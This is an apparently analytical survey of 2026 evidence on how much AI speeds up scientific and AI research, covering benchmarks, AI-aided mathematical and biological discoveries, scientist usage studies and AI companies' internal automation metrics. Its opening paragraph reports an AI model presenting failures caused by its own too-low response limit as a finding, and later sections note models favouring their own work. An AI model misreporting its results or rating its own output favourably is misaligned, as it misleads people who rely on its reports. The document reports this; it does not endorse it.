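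GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set the limit on the length of their responses too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A person who accepted the report without checking it would have been misled about those abilities.

Hong repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a serious weakness if companies want AI to check work done by AI.

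AI systems also succeeded at some tasks. Two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. Hong and colleagues had already dropped a simple chart-making task from the October round because Fable 5.1 could usually do it at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that work.

Small errors also add up over a long project. If a project has ten steps and AI gets each one right 90% of the time, it will complete the project without a mistake only 35% of the time. At 99% per step, the figure is 90%. The score on a benchmark that tests single steps would rise modestly, from 90% to 99%, while the share of projects that AI could finish alone would grow to about two and a half times its earlier level. Practical value can therefore lag well behind test scores for years and then catch up quickly.

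Paid freelance work may already show this pattern. The Remote Labor Index measures the share of real projects, in fields such as design and data analysis, on which AI does at least as well as a paid professional. The best system scored 2.5% when the index appeared in October 2025. Human Progress reported 16.1% for Claude Fable 5 in mid-2026, and Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 that November. Few of these projects resemble scientific research, but they require AI to deliver complete work that a client would accept.

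## Case reports of discoveries made with AI

Controlled tests can only use questions whose answers someone knows how to score. In 2026, companies and universities also used AI on questions nobody had answered, and documented some of the results well enough for a comparison. The important facts about each discovery are how much work the AI did, what people contributed, how long the result took to check and what has come of it since.

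### The Navier–Stokes solution

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air, water and blood move. Mathematicians had long wondered whether the equations allow a fluid that starts off moving smoothly to reach infinite speed within a finite time. No real fluid can do that, so the equations would stop being accurate at that point. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for an answer. Only one of the seven had been solved before 2026, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*.

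On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that infinite speeds are possible in a fluid. In its solution, the fluid forms a vortex that spirals inwards, stretching and speeding up as it shrinks, while the fluid's total energy stays finite. A smooth outside force acts on the fluid, which the official problem statement allows.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the search in unusual detail. Staff began on 1 September, after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two of the Millennium problems. They used a model still in training and set groups of agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few easier problems. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to solve one of the easier problems, which is similar to the Navier–Stokes problem but concerns fluids without viscosity (internal friction).

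Staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used OpenAI's coding tool to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the others. About 88 hours after the first agents started, a group of roughly 10,000 had a proof. The amount of work was:

10,000 agents × 88 hours = 880,000 agent-hours

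A person working 2,000 hours a year would need 440 years to put in as much time. The true figure may be lower because some agents joined partway through, or higher because agents write faster than people. The agents produced about 130 billion tokens on this problem. Chan and colleagues count half a million tokens as a researcher's working day, which would make this over 1,000 working years.

Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. The share for Navier–Stokes would be $6.5 million, or about $15,000 for each of the 440 working years.

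Checking the proof took much less time. GPT-6 Astra took 17 hours to translate it into Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step, and to complete the verification.

The proof gives aircraft designers and weather forecasters no new tool, but mathematicians soon went beyond it. In November Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released another proof, made with a lot of help from AI, that infinite speeds can arise without any outside force. The mathematician Terence Tao reported it on his blog.

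Buckmaster and Alpöge are also in a dispute with OpenAI over credit. Before OpenAI's announcement, they had solved a version of the problem for fluids without viscosity. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about their unpublished work. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before it was released. It accepts that the pair solved their version first and does not intend to claim the prize. However, it "cannot rule out" that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. Axios points out that this leaves researchers unsure whether they can safely use an AI company's tools on unpublished discoveries.

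Even if no data leaked, the rumours helped OpenAI by suggesting that problems of this kind were now within reach. Without them, the company would probably not have spent millions of dollars on the attempt that week. The agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, but they did not decide that it was worth trying.

### The minimum spanning tree algorithm

Suppose a company wants to link a set of towns by cable and knows what each possible connection would cost. Computer scientists call the cheapest set of connections that links every town the minimum spanning tree. The fastest conceivable method of finding it takes linear time, meaning that the work grows only in proportion to the number of possible connections. A method that relies on random choices achieved this in 1995, but nobody had found one that always achieves it without random choices.

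In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song (2026), in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, gave a method for finding a minimum spanning tree in linear time without using randomness. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, calls finding such a method a huge problem that had been open for decades. His wife, also a computer scientist, spent about two years on it. He quotes the three researchers as saying that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", in this case GPT-6.2 Astra at high effort settings. The researchers carefully verified the argument, then simplified and clarified it.

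The practical gain is tiny. The best earlier method took slightly more than linear time, but the extra factor grows so slowly that it stays below five for any network people could build. Theorists still wanted to know whether the factor was necessary.

Other researchers built on the result within a week. The original paper left open how many cost comparisons the computer needs per connection. On 27 November L. Eriksson reported that 944 are always enough. Bosagh Zadeh (2026), in *Lowerbound for Minimum Spanning Tree*, soon cut this to 5.824, using ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool to develop the argument. He also proved that any method needs at least 1.641 on some large networks. The best general lower bound had been one half since 2002.

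For a network with a million possible connections, these limits come to 944 million and 5.8 million comparisons. A textbook method from 1956 needs at most 19 million. The limit for the first explicit version of the new theory was therefore about 50 times higher than the textbook method's, and the limit for the improved version, a few days later, was about three times lower. These figures count only comparisons and not the computer's other work, so the new method may still be slower in practice.

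In *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path and Minimum Cut, Almost*, Gholami and Hajiaghayi (2026) use linear-time spanning trees as one part of a faster way to find the weakest point in a network. They cite both the new method and the randomised one from 1995, so they may not have needed the new one.

### The CRISPR-like enzyme system

Some of the most useful tools in biology began when somebody noticed an oddity in nature. CRISPR, for example, was at first an unusual pattern of repeats in bacterial DNA. In spring 2026 Anthropic formed a research group to find out whether AI could make such discoveries routinely. That September it announced a first result in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (Anthropic, 2026).

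About 950 Claude agents examined more than 200,000 sequences and found a previously unknown enzyme system in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. *Anthropic's Claude Discovers New Enzyme System* (Kanchwala) reports that researchers then confirmed the finding in laboratory tests and that Anthropic calls the system ART. One agent had spotted repeats in the DNA by eye, according to *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026).

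The search took 21 hours and used about 20,000 agent-hours. That is about ten working years, a small fraction of the effort behind the Navier–Stokes proof. Anthropic says its scientists gave "only high-level direction".

In early October, nobody knew what the ART system does. Gene editing with CRISPR came 25 years after somebody first noticed the repeats, so AI has sped up the noticing, which was not the slow step. It could still shorten the later steps if agents can work out a system's function from its DNA and from related systems, but Anthropic has not shown this for ART.

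This discovery also led to a dispute, which Hunt (2026) reported for CNN in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said the discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic had said that it does not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot read them.

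If the Copenhagen team had already found the system, the case is weak evidence that AI can discover things people cannot. It would still show that agents can do in a day what may take a specialist group much longer.

### A drug designed with AI

Drugs take longer to test than enzymes. Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, is one of the drugs designed with AI that are furthest along in development. It is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico used one AI system to choose which protein to block and another to propose molecules that would block it. Chemists then made and tested the most promising molecules.

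| Stage | Date |
|---|---|
| Search for a target begins | About mid-2019 |
| Insilico selects the molecule | February 2021 |
| First dose in a person | November 2021 |
| Main phase 1 trial, for safety in healthy people, begins | February 2022 |
| Phase 2a trial, in patients, begins | Mid-2023 |
| Phase 2a results published | June 2025 |

The phase 2a trial had 71 patients and lasted 12 weeks. Patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while the average for those on a placebo fell by 20 millilitres. This is encouraging, but each group had only about 18 patients, and the drug still needed larger and longer trials.

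The psoriasis drug zasocitinib has gone further. Its owner, Takeda, reported successful phase 3 trials in December 2025. Its discoverers relied heavily on computer simulations of the physics of molecules, so whether AI designed it depends on what counts as AI.

Rentosertib took about six years from the start of the search to the phase 2a results, and design took only a quarter of that time. Anthropic has said that one of its models sped up parts of drug design about tenfold, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. If all of rentosertib's design had gone ten times as fast, the drug would still have taken a little over four and a half years to reach those results. AI would save more time by choosing drugs that are less likely to fail, because most drugs that enter trials never reach patients, but that effect can't be measured from one drug.

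### Proofs and experiments

The cases differ much more in how long the results take to check than in how long they took to find.

| Discovery | Time to find | Time to check |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes solution | 88 hours | 17 hours |
| Enzyme system | 21 hours | Function still unknown two weeks after the announcement |
| Rentosertib | About 18 months | More than four years, and unfinished |

Quick checking makes unreliable agents useful in large numbers. It also lets a mathematician trust a Lean proof without trusting the AI that wrote it. Somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question, but the statement is far shorter than the proof. Because checking is quick, the next researcher can start at once, which is how the limit for spanning trees fell from 944 to 5.824 within days.

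Biologists have some of this advantage. A computer can confirm that the repeats Claude found are in the viral DNA, although it cannot determine their function. AlphaFold's developers could score it against structures that laboratories had already measured. Someone has to measure new proteins, however, and according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, testing Claude's protein designs took weeks "whatever the software".

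Some mathematics is also slow to check. For the spanning tree algorithm, the three researchers had to verify the AI's argument themselves. If AI can write a formal version of every proof, as GPT-6 Astra did for Navier–Stokes, that delay will mostly disappear. Similar improvements in software won't shorten the time a patient's lungs take to respond.

### Solving problems and understanding them

A checked proof may still teach people very little. Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, argued in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal, which is understanding. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems in many fields, but objected to companies using famous problems as a benchmark.

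The medallists explain that a solution to a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new ideas. Other mathematicians would discuss and simplify these ideas for years, until students could learn them from a textbook. AI companies often rush to announce solutions without properly explaining the new methods or the earlier work they rely on. The medallists fear that a flood of true-or-false answers could damage the field if nobody takes the time to absorb them. By 18 September the statement had more than 7,000 signatures.

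In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied that these objections "will not age well". Nguyen agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that mathematicians' idea of understanding has changed before. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, fills thousands of pages that no single person can fully absorb. Interpreting what AI produces may take many mathematicians, which Nguyen does not think is necessarily a flaw.

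The record so far supports both sides. Aaronson (2026) posted the abstract of a talk whose speaker offers a "mental map" of an AI proof, because the original write-up was not especially readable to human mathematicians. By contrast, the spanning tree paper's human authors simplified the argument before releasing it, and others used it within days. An AI proof can therefore add to understanding quickly if skilled people explain or simplify it, but there are far fewer such people than AI agents.

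This matters for other sciences too. A biologist can use a drug without knowing why it works, but a theorem about idealised fluids is useful mainly for its ideas. If people take months to absorb what agents produce in days, counting solved problems will exaggerate how much faster mathematics is advancing. The exaggeration will shrink if later AI systems can use the unread proofs, as OpenAI's agents did when staff gave them the solution for fluids without viscosity.

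### Missing failures and uncertain credit

All these cases came to public attention because they succeeded. A company that tries ten problems and solves them all looks the same in the news as one that tries a thousand and announces the ten it solved.

OpenAI's account is useful because it includes some of the failures. The agents attempted every open Millennium problem and announced a solution to only one, although staff cut the other attempts short. More than half of the 300 billion tokens went to problems other than Navier–Stokes. Anthropic has described how about 950 agents found one enzyme system, but it has not said how many other searches found nothing or how many promising patterns the laboratory rejected. A forecast of AI's effect on science would need a success rate, which nobody can calculate without such numbers.

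The human contribution is just as hard to measure. The subtitle of Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* credits the Navier–Stokes result to mathematicians at OpenAI. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem*, no mathematician came up with the solution and the agents worked "largely autonomously". Both descriptions fit OpenAI's account, in which people wrote none of the proof but redirected the search at least twice.

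Researchers who use AI now often describe how they used it, and three papers on spanning trees from November 2026 show how much the arrangements vary:

- In *Flows in High Degree Places* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 discovered a first algorithm and a proof that the problem is hard. The researchers then simplified both.
- In *A Low-Diameter Nash-Williams–Tutte Theorem* (2026), GPT-6 Astra suggested that an earlier result could be stronger and offered an approach. The researchers examined it, then developed a proof with a substantially different structure.
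- In *Constant-Round Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces* (2026), the researchers developed the main ideas "through discussions" with GPT-6 Astra.

The first two statements at least distinguish what the model did from what people did. The third leaves unclear whether the decisive idea came from the model or the model only helped its users find it. Researchers who want credit have reason to understate AI's part, and AI companies that want customers have reason to overstate it.

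A fair comparison would give similar sets of problems to skilled people with AI and skilled people without it, and record every attempt. A collection of success stories cannot replace that, but a single case report can prove that something is possible. Before September 2026 a sceptic could argue that AI would never solve a Millennium problem, and one solution refuted that.

### Whether mathematics shows a sudden jump

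AI has gone further in mathematics than in any other science, so mathematics is the best place to look for the change that Bensinger predicts. In September 2025, Aaronson judged that AI could almost certainly not write a whole research paper but could help an expert who was stuck (quoted in Willison 2025). AI's record over the following months was very different from what he described.

| Date | Event |
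|---|---|
| May 2026 | An OpenAI model solves a geometry problem that Paul Erdős posed in 1946 |
| September 2026 | OpenAI's agents solve the Navier–Stokes problem |
| Early November 2026 | AI proves a 2009 conjecture about quantum computing by Aaronson and Andris Ambainis |
| November 2026 | Claude and Alpöge prove the Riemann hypothesis |
| 23 November 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI separately prove the 1979 conjecture about computational difficulty |
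| 24 November 2026 | OpenAI settles how fast computers can multiply large tables of numbers |

According to Futurism, OpenAI said the first of these results was the first time AI had autonomously solved a prominent open problem central to a field of mathematics. The last result was a shock even after the others. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) writes that he had never expected a proof of this kind to be much easier than settling P versus NP, the most famous open question in computer science. Many of his colleagues had been extremely confident of a different answer.

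AI went from being a helpful assistant to proving the most famous conjectures in about 14 months, which is certainly fast. It is less clear whether the change was also discontinuous, because nobody has a measure of mathematical ability with a long enough trend to calculate a jump in years, as AI Impacts does. The Erdős problem was solved more than three months before Navier–Stokes, so people who followed the field had some warning. The two companies also published proofs of the 1979 conjecture on the same day and, as far as Aaronson could tell, used similar methods. That looks more like the crowded field Christiano describes than like a single inventor with a secret.

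The best evidence for a jump is OpenAI's remark that its new internal model showed a "step change" in performance. OpenAI had been training the model only since 28 August and described it as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, but has not published the scores that would show how large the step was.

Steady improvement could also have produced this burst of solutions. Famous open problems are problems that good mathematicians have tried and failed to solve, so they cluster just beyond human ability. An AI system that improves at a constant rate would solve few of them until it reached that level, and then many in quick succession. If that is what happened, the pace may fall once only the hardest problems are left. P versus NP was still open after AI had solved every problem in the table.

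Proving theorems is also only part of a mathematician's work, and people still choose most of the problems and interpret the results. AI is now better than people at finding some proofs, but it has not yet met Bensinger's marker, even in mathematics.

The evidence that mathematical ability carries over to other sciences is mixed. The same family of models has proved the Riemann hypothesis, designed proteins that bind to their targets and searched viral DNA, as we would expect if one general ability lay behind all three. But Anthropic's biology group also trains Claude in biology, and the company had to build a laboratory. Companies deliberately restrict some of this ability as well. Claude Fable 5's safety filters pass some requests to an older model, and a user quoted by pharmaphorum complained that the filters interfered with legitimate medical research.

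None of the biological discoveries is yet comparable to the Riemann hypothesis. AI may be worse at biology than at mathematics, or it may already have made equally good guesses that nobody has had time to test. Biologists could begin to find out which explanation is right by having AI predict what ART does before they finish the experiments, and then repeating this for many other unexplained enzyme systems.

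## Records of how AI is used in science and inside AI companies

Most scientists who use AI do so to read papers, analyse data and write, and AI companies keep records of this everyday use. In autumn 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a study of how scientists use their products. The companies also measure how much of their own research AI does, which is an early test of whether AI speeds up AI progress.

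### Three studies of scientists

Codreanu and colleagues, from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, drew on 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini, a list of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models and a survey of 637 scientists. Because the interactions came from all sorts of users, the researchers removed those unrelated to work, kept only the occupations where research is concentrated, and then separated the scientists from everyone else in those occupations.

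*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than 580,000 messages from 1,819 scientists who had free access to ChatGPT through an OpenAI programme, and surveyed 251 of them. Software sorted the messages by activity. The researchers did not read them, which protected the scientists' privacy but meant nobody could check the sorting by hand, according to *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026).

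Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) covers 207,049 research sessions from August and September and a survey of 528 scientists. One language model picked out the scientific research sessions, and another matched each one to one of 7,262 research tasks in SciNet, a database that also estimates how much time researchers spend on each task. 박 (2026) reports in *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* that in a trial on 5,000 invented sessions, the software got the field right 83% of the time and the exact task 69% of the time. Those errors would make claims about a single task unreliable, but they matter much less for broad categories. The sample includes only personal accounts, so it leaves out laboratories that buy Claude for their staff.

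The table compares Anthropic's records with SciNet's estimates of how researchers divide their research time. Claude Code is Anthropic's programming tool.

| Activity | Share of research time | Share of Claude sessions | Share of Claude Code sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering data | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Analysing data | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Writing and communication | 16.0% | 32.0% | 17.6% |
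| Ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% |

The surveyed scientists ranked ideas as the most important activity for their results and gathering data as the second. Relative to the time they spend on each activity, they use Claude least for these two. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) lists possible reasons: gathering data is often physical work, some scientists prefer to think of their own ideas or consider AI bad at it, and some discussion of ideas may happen in sessions that the software filed under another task.

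Use also varies by field. Computer scientists make up 4.3% of the world's researchers but account for 32.7% of Claude Code research sessions. Chemists and medical researchers account for a smaller share of Claude use than of the world's researchers.

OpenAI's study found a similar pattern. Reading made up 28% of the average scientist's research messages and writing 27%. But 68% of the scientists had also sent ChatGPT at least three messages to explore or refine research ideas. In 23% of the messages about ideas, they asked ChatGPT to propose a research question. In most of the others, they asked for help with a question or idea of their own. Liao told reporters that nobody yet knows how many of AI's ideas end up in published papers.

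Google's study also found that scientists use specialised models about as much as they use coding assistants. They use language models for general work such as coding and writing, and specialised models for predictions and simulations in their own field. So far, scientists have used general systems alongside specialised ones rather than in place of them, much as Claude relied on existing programs when it designed proteins.

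### Time saved and time spent checking

AI saved the scientists in Google's survey nearly seven hours a week, and they put most of that time back into research. Scientists in OpenAI's survey estimated that AI made them about 1.9 times as productive at the same quality of work. They thought that without AI, coding would take nearly three times as long and developing ideas twice as long.

These estimates are compatible if the figure of 1.9 applies only to tasks for which scientists use AI. At that rate, a scientist who saves seven hours a week is doing tasks in eight hours that used to take about 15. The work in the other 25 hours of a 40-hour week takes as long as before, so the scientist gets about a fifth more done overall.

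Scientists spend some of the time that AI saves them on checking its output. Codreanu told Hall that 89% of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of the saving on checking, and 46% spend more than a quarter. A scientist who saves seven hours and spends a quarter of them checking is left with just over five. In OpenAI's study, scientists asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its work after about a third of requests, and they did so more often when a request needed more expertise. AI therefore seems to save proportionally less time on the hardest work.

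All these savings are the scientists' own estimates. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville told *Nature* that people are bad at judging their own productivity and that AI enthusiasts are worse. METR's first randomised trial supports him, since programmers thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down. Both surveys also probably attracted people who like AI. Google recruited its respondents from online panels, and OpenAI surveyed scientists who had signed up for ChatGPT.

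OpenAI's most widely quoted figure, that 98% of scientists expect AI to speed up discovery, is even further from a measurement. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026), the scientists imagined an important discovery that would take ten years without AI and guessed when it would come with AI. About half chose three to six years sooner, which would make research on it 1.4 to 2.5 times as fast.

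AI might help scientists more by taking over work that isn't research. SciNet estimates that researchers spend 63.4% of their working time on other work, such as teaching and reviewing. If AI did all of that work, they would have 2.7 times as many hours for research without working longer.

### More hypotheses than experiments

In Google's survey, 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years towards later stages, such as physical experiments and collecting data, and 41% had a bigger backlog of untested hypotheses than before.

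Research can speed up even while the backlog of untested hypotheses grows. Suppose a laboratory used to think of ten hypotheses a month and test all ten. If AI helps it to think of 15 and test 11, the backlog grows by four a month, even though the laboratory is testing 10% more than before. The extra hypotheses are also useful, but only if the laboratory can tell which are most promising, so that it can test the best 11 of the 15.

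The survey didn't measure the quality of the additional hypotheses. Language models make it very easy to produce plausible suggestions, so some of the backlog may consist of ideas that nobody would have bothered to write down before. Still, the answers match what economic models of bottlenecks predict when AI speeds up desk work much more than laboratory work.

### Anthropic's scenarios for faster research

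Anthropic's study also estimates how much AI could speed up research. A language model first scored every task in SciNet for how well AI could in theory do it. These scores fairly closely match how scientists use Claude. The highest-scoring fifth of tasks makes up about twice as large a share of Claude sessions as it does of researchers' time, and about four times as large a share of Claude Code sessions. Scientists hardly use Claude for the lowest-scoring fifth, which includes most physical work.

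The economists then model a field's output as the combined result of its tasks, and calculate how much more research the field would produce if AI sped up some tasks and left the others unchanged. With AI's current abilities, output would roughly double in statistics and computer science. If AI did every task that involves no physical work, output in those fields would rise by up to 15 or 16 times. The economists present these numbers as consequences of their assumptions, not as forecasts.

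Benjamin Jones's 2025 model gives a 16-fold ceiling when AI leaves a quarter of today's research costs untouched, assuming a laboratory can spend its savings on whatever is still scarce. If every project instead had to go through the remaining steps one after another at the old speed, a 16-fold speedup would require those steps to take up no more than a sixteenth of the project's current time. Statisticians' projects may be close to meeting that condition, but those of biologists who wait for cells to grow are not.

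The doubling at current abilities is close to the 1.9-fold gain in OpenAI's survey, but this is weak confirmation because the doubling is based on a language model's opinion of what AI can do, and the survey figure on scientists' opinions of their own work.

### What publication records show

If AI were already making scientists much more productive, the effect should eventually appear in what they publish. Physics World reports that the sociologist James Evans and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. But AI-assisted research covered a range of topics almost 5% narrower and was concentrated in established areas with a lot of data, where AI tools work best.

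The difference in output is too large to be the effect of AI alone. Big, well-funded groups are more likely to adopt new tools, and they would publish more even without AI. Most of the papers also predate modern language models, so the "AI" in them is usually a specialised program for tasks such as classifying images. A better test would follow the same scientists before and after they began to use AI, and compare them with similar colleagues who did not use it.

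Language models will make papers an even poorer measure of discovery, because writing papers is one of the things they speed up most. Drafting a manuscript was the most common single task in Anthropic's records, at 18.6% of Claude sessions. Scientists who write up their work faster may publish more papers without discovering anything more. Citations measure attention, and a fashionable method can attract attention even if it is wrong.

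Researchers also have trouble telling which papers involved AI. Sebastian Porsdam Mann, an ethicist at the University of Copenhagen, says that most journals allow authors to use AI if they declare it, but that few authors declare it. More than a quarter of the scientists in OpenAI's study had used ChatGPT to peer-review manuscripts, although many journals restrict or forbid this.

The narrowing is easier to believe because a different kind of evidence also supports it. Scientists in Google's survey reported a tilt towards safer questions. Elisabeth Bik, a consultant on scientific integrity, worries that people who ask AI for ideas will end up working on the same popular topics. Yet the surveyed scientists also said that AI gave them more insights from other fields, which is the benefit Bensinger expects from combining the sciences. These findings can both be true if each scientist explores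 more widely than before but AI leads them all to the same topics, making science as a whole narrower.

Evans and colleagues suggest building AI systems that help scientists collect new kinds of data, rather than only analyse existing data. Such systems would also ease the shortage of experiments.

### Code and research by Claude

AI companies are the best place to look for an early acceleration because their work is mostly digital, they get the newest models first, and their staff know how to use them.

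Anthropic's staff went from using Claude as an assistant to having it write nearly all their code. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025. Respondents used Claude in about 60% of their work and estimated that it made them 50% more productive, but more than half said they could fully hand over at most a fifth of their work. Chan and colleagues report that Claude's share of the company's approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. By September it was over 90%, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (2026), which cites a securities filing. According to the same filing, the daily amount of code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times its 2024 level.

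Code is only part of AI research, so Anthropic has also tried to measure AI's role in the research as a whole. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report three things: how much of their research AI does, how well people oversee it, and how they divide their compute. To measure the first, Anthropic collected about 15,000 research tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and grouped them into categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated AI's part in it on a scale from no involvement to complete autonomy.

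IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads when it does most of a task from high-level instructions while people supervise. It was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but it ran none of the measured work entirely by itself.

A modest improvement could have produced the rise from 1% to 26% in six months. The measure counts only tasks on which Claude did enough to be called the leader, and in February it may have been just short of that on many tasks. The ratings may also be too generous, because Claude was judging Claude's work, and Epoch AI found that models preferred their own work to better work by people.

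Even if the 26% is accurate, it does not imply a large speedup. If Claude did that part of the work instantly and the rest went no faster, research would go 1.35 times as fast. Collaboration on the remaining tasks adds to this, but the measure doesn't capture how much.

Anthropic has also tested Claude's judgement, which would matter more than its speed. Researchers took difficult moments from real research sessions and compared Claude's choice of next step with the human's. Claude's choice held up 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. This is evidence that AI is getting better at directing research as well as carrying it out. But people have the most room for improvement at difficult moments, so Claude's advantage may be smaller in ordinary work.

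Anthropic's estimate of how much AI speeds up its research overall is much lower than its figures for code. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company said in its August 2026 risk report that AI was making its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled its speed.

### Why 45 times as much code is not 45 times the progress

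Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, analysed an earlier Anthropic figure of an eightfold rise in code in the second quarter of 2026. If engineers used to spend half their time coding, and every project needs fixed amounts of code and of other work, such as deciding what to build, then even instantaneous coding would only double the number of projects they finish and the amount of code they write. Kwa concludes that an eightfold rise means engineers are writing a lot of code they previously had no time for, and that this code is probably worth less than the code they would have written anyway. Kwa notes that some colleagues at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

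In Anthropic's 2025 survey, staff estimated that they would not have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work without Claude. That work included interactive charts, documentation, extra tests and small repairs. These were useful, but people had left them undone because other work was more valuable.

The gain shrinks again on the way from an engineer's work to a better AI system. The next table follows it through three steps, each based on a made-up but reasonable assumption:

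- Coding was half of an engineer's job, and code can partly replace other work. In the formula for an elasticity of 1, the amount of work done then grows with the square root of the amount of code.
- Software progress depends equally on this work and on the compute available for experiments, which stays the same. This takes the square root again.
- Half of AI progress comes from software and half from extra hardware, which arrives at its usual pace.

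| | If code rises 8-fold | If code rises 45-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Work done per engineer | 2.8 times | 6.7 times |
| Pace of software progress | 1.7 times | 2.6 times |
| Pace of AI progress overall | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |

Other assumptions could raise or lower the last row, but it would nearly always be far below the first. The effect has been small so far but may grow, because much of the loss in the table comes from work that people still do, and AI is taking over more of that work. Automating that work would not remove the limit on compute for experiments.

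Anthropic accepts that the eightfold rise overstates the gain. According to the blog tokenfeed, about 130 employees estimated in an internal survey that AI made them four times as productive, and the company thinks the real figure is somewhat lower.

### Google's steady trend

Google DeepMind found no significant acceleration in its own progress. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) that AI wrote most of the company's production code by October, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more compute and more investment in the organisation.

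A month later, however, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he said this in an interview published on 29 November.

The two statements don't necessarily conflict. The interview came later, and AI may have become more useful in between.

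AI could also contribute a lot while progress stays on trend, if it supplies the extra effort that research needs as discoveries get harder. The October finding therefore shows that Google's progress had not sped up, but not how much AI contributed. Measuring that would require knowing how fast Google would have progressed without AI, and the company has no comparable laboratory that works without it.

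The same problem affects evidence of acceleration. Progress on Anthropic's index has sped up 1.9-fold since October 2025, but the company also spent far more on compute over that period. Nobody has separated the effect of AI assistance from that of the extra compute.

OpenAI has said that it uses AI "in practically all parts of the company", including agents that help to train, evaluate and secure future models. Google has made a similar statement about coding, technical design and research ideas. Chan and colleagues quote both statements, which are evidence of how widely the companies use AI. However, AI could be widely used and still save each employee very little time.

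### Checks by outsiders

Companies have reasons to present these figures in ways that suit them. Rapid automation impresses investors and customers, while a steady trend may reassure regulators. Anthropic's chief executive has also called for AI companies to slow down together, and evidence that AI is building AI supports that case. These incentives don't make the figures false, but each company chooses what to measure and publish.

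METR (2026), an outside research group, concluded that the evidence did not adequately support the argument about AI research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR gave little weight to Anthropic's survey of its staff because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse and earlier research had shown that people judge such things badly. It also criticised the argument for overlooking that AI research could speed up substantially before AI does all of it.

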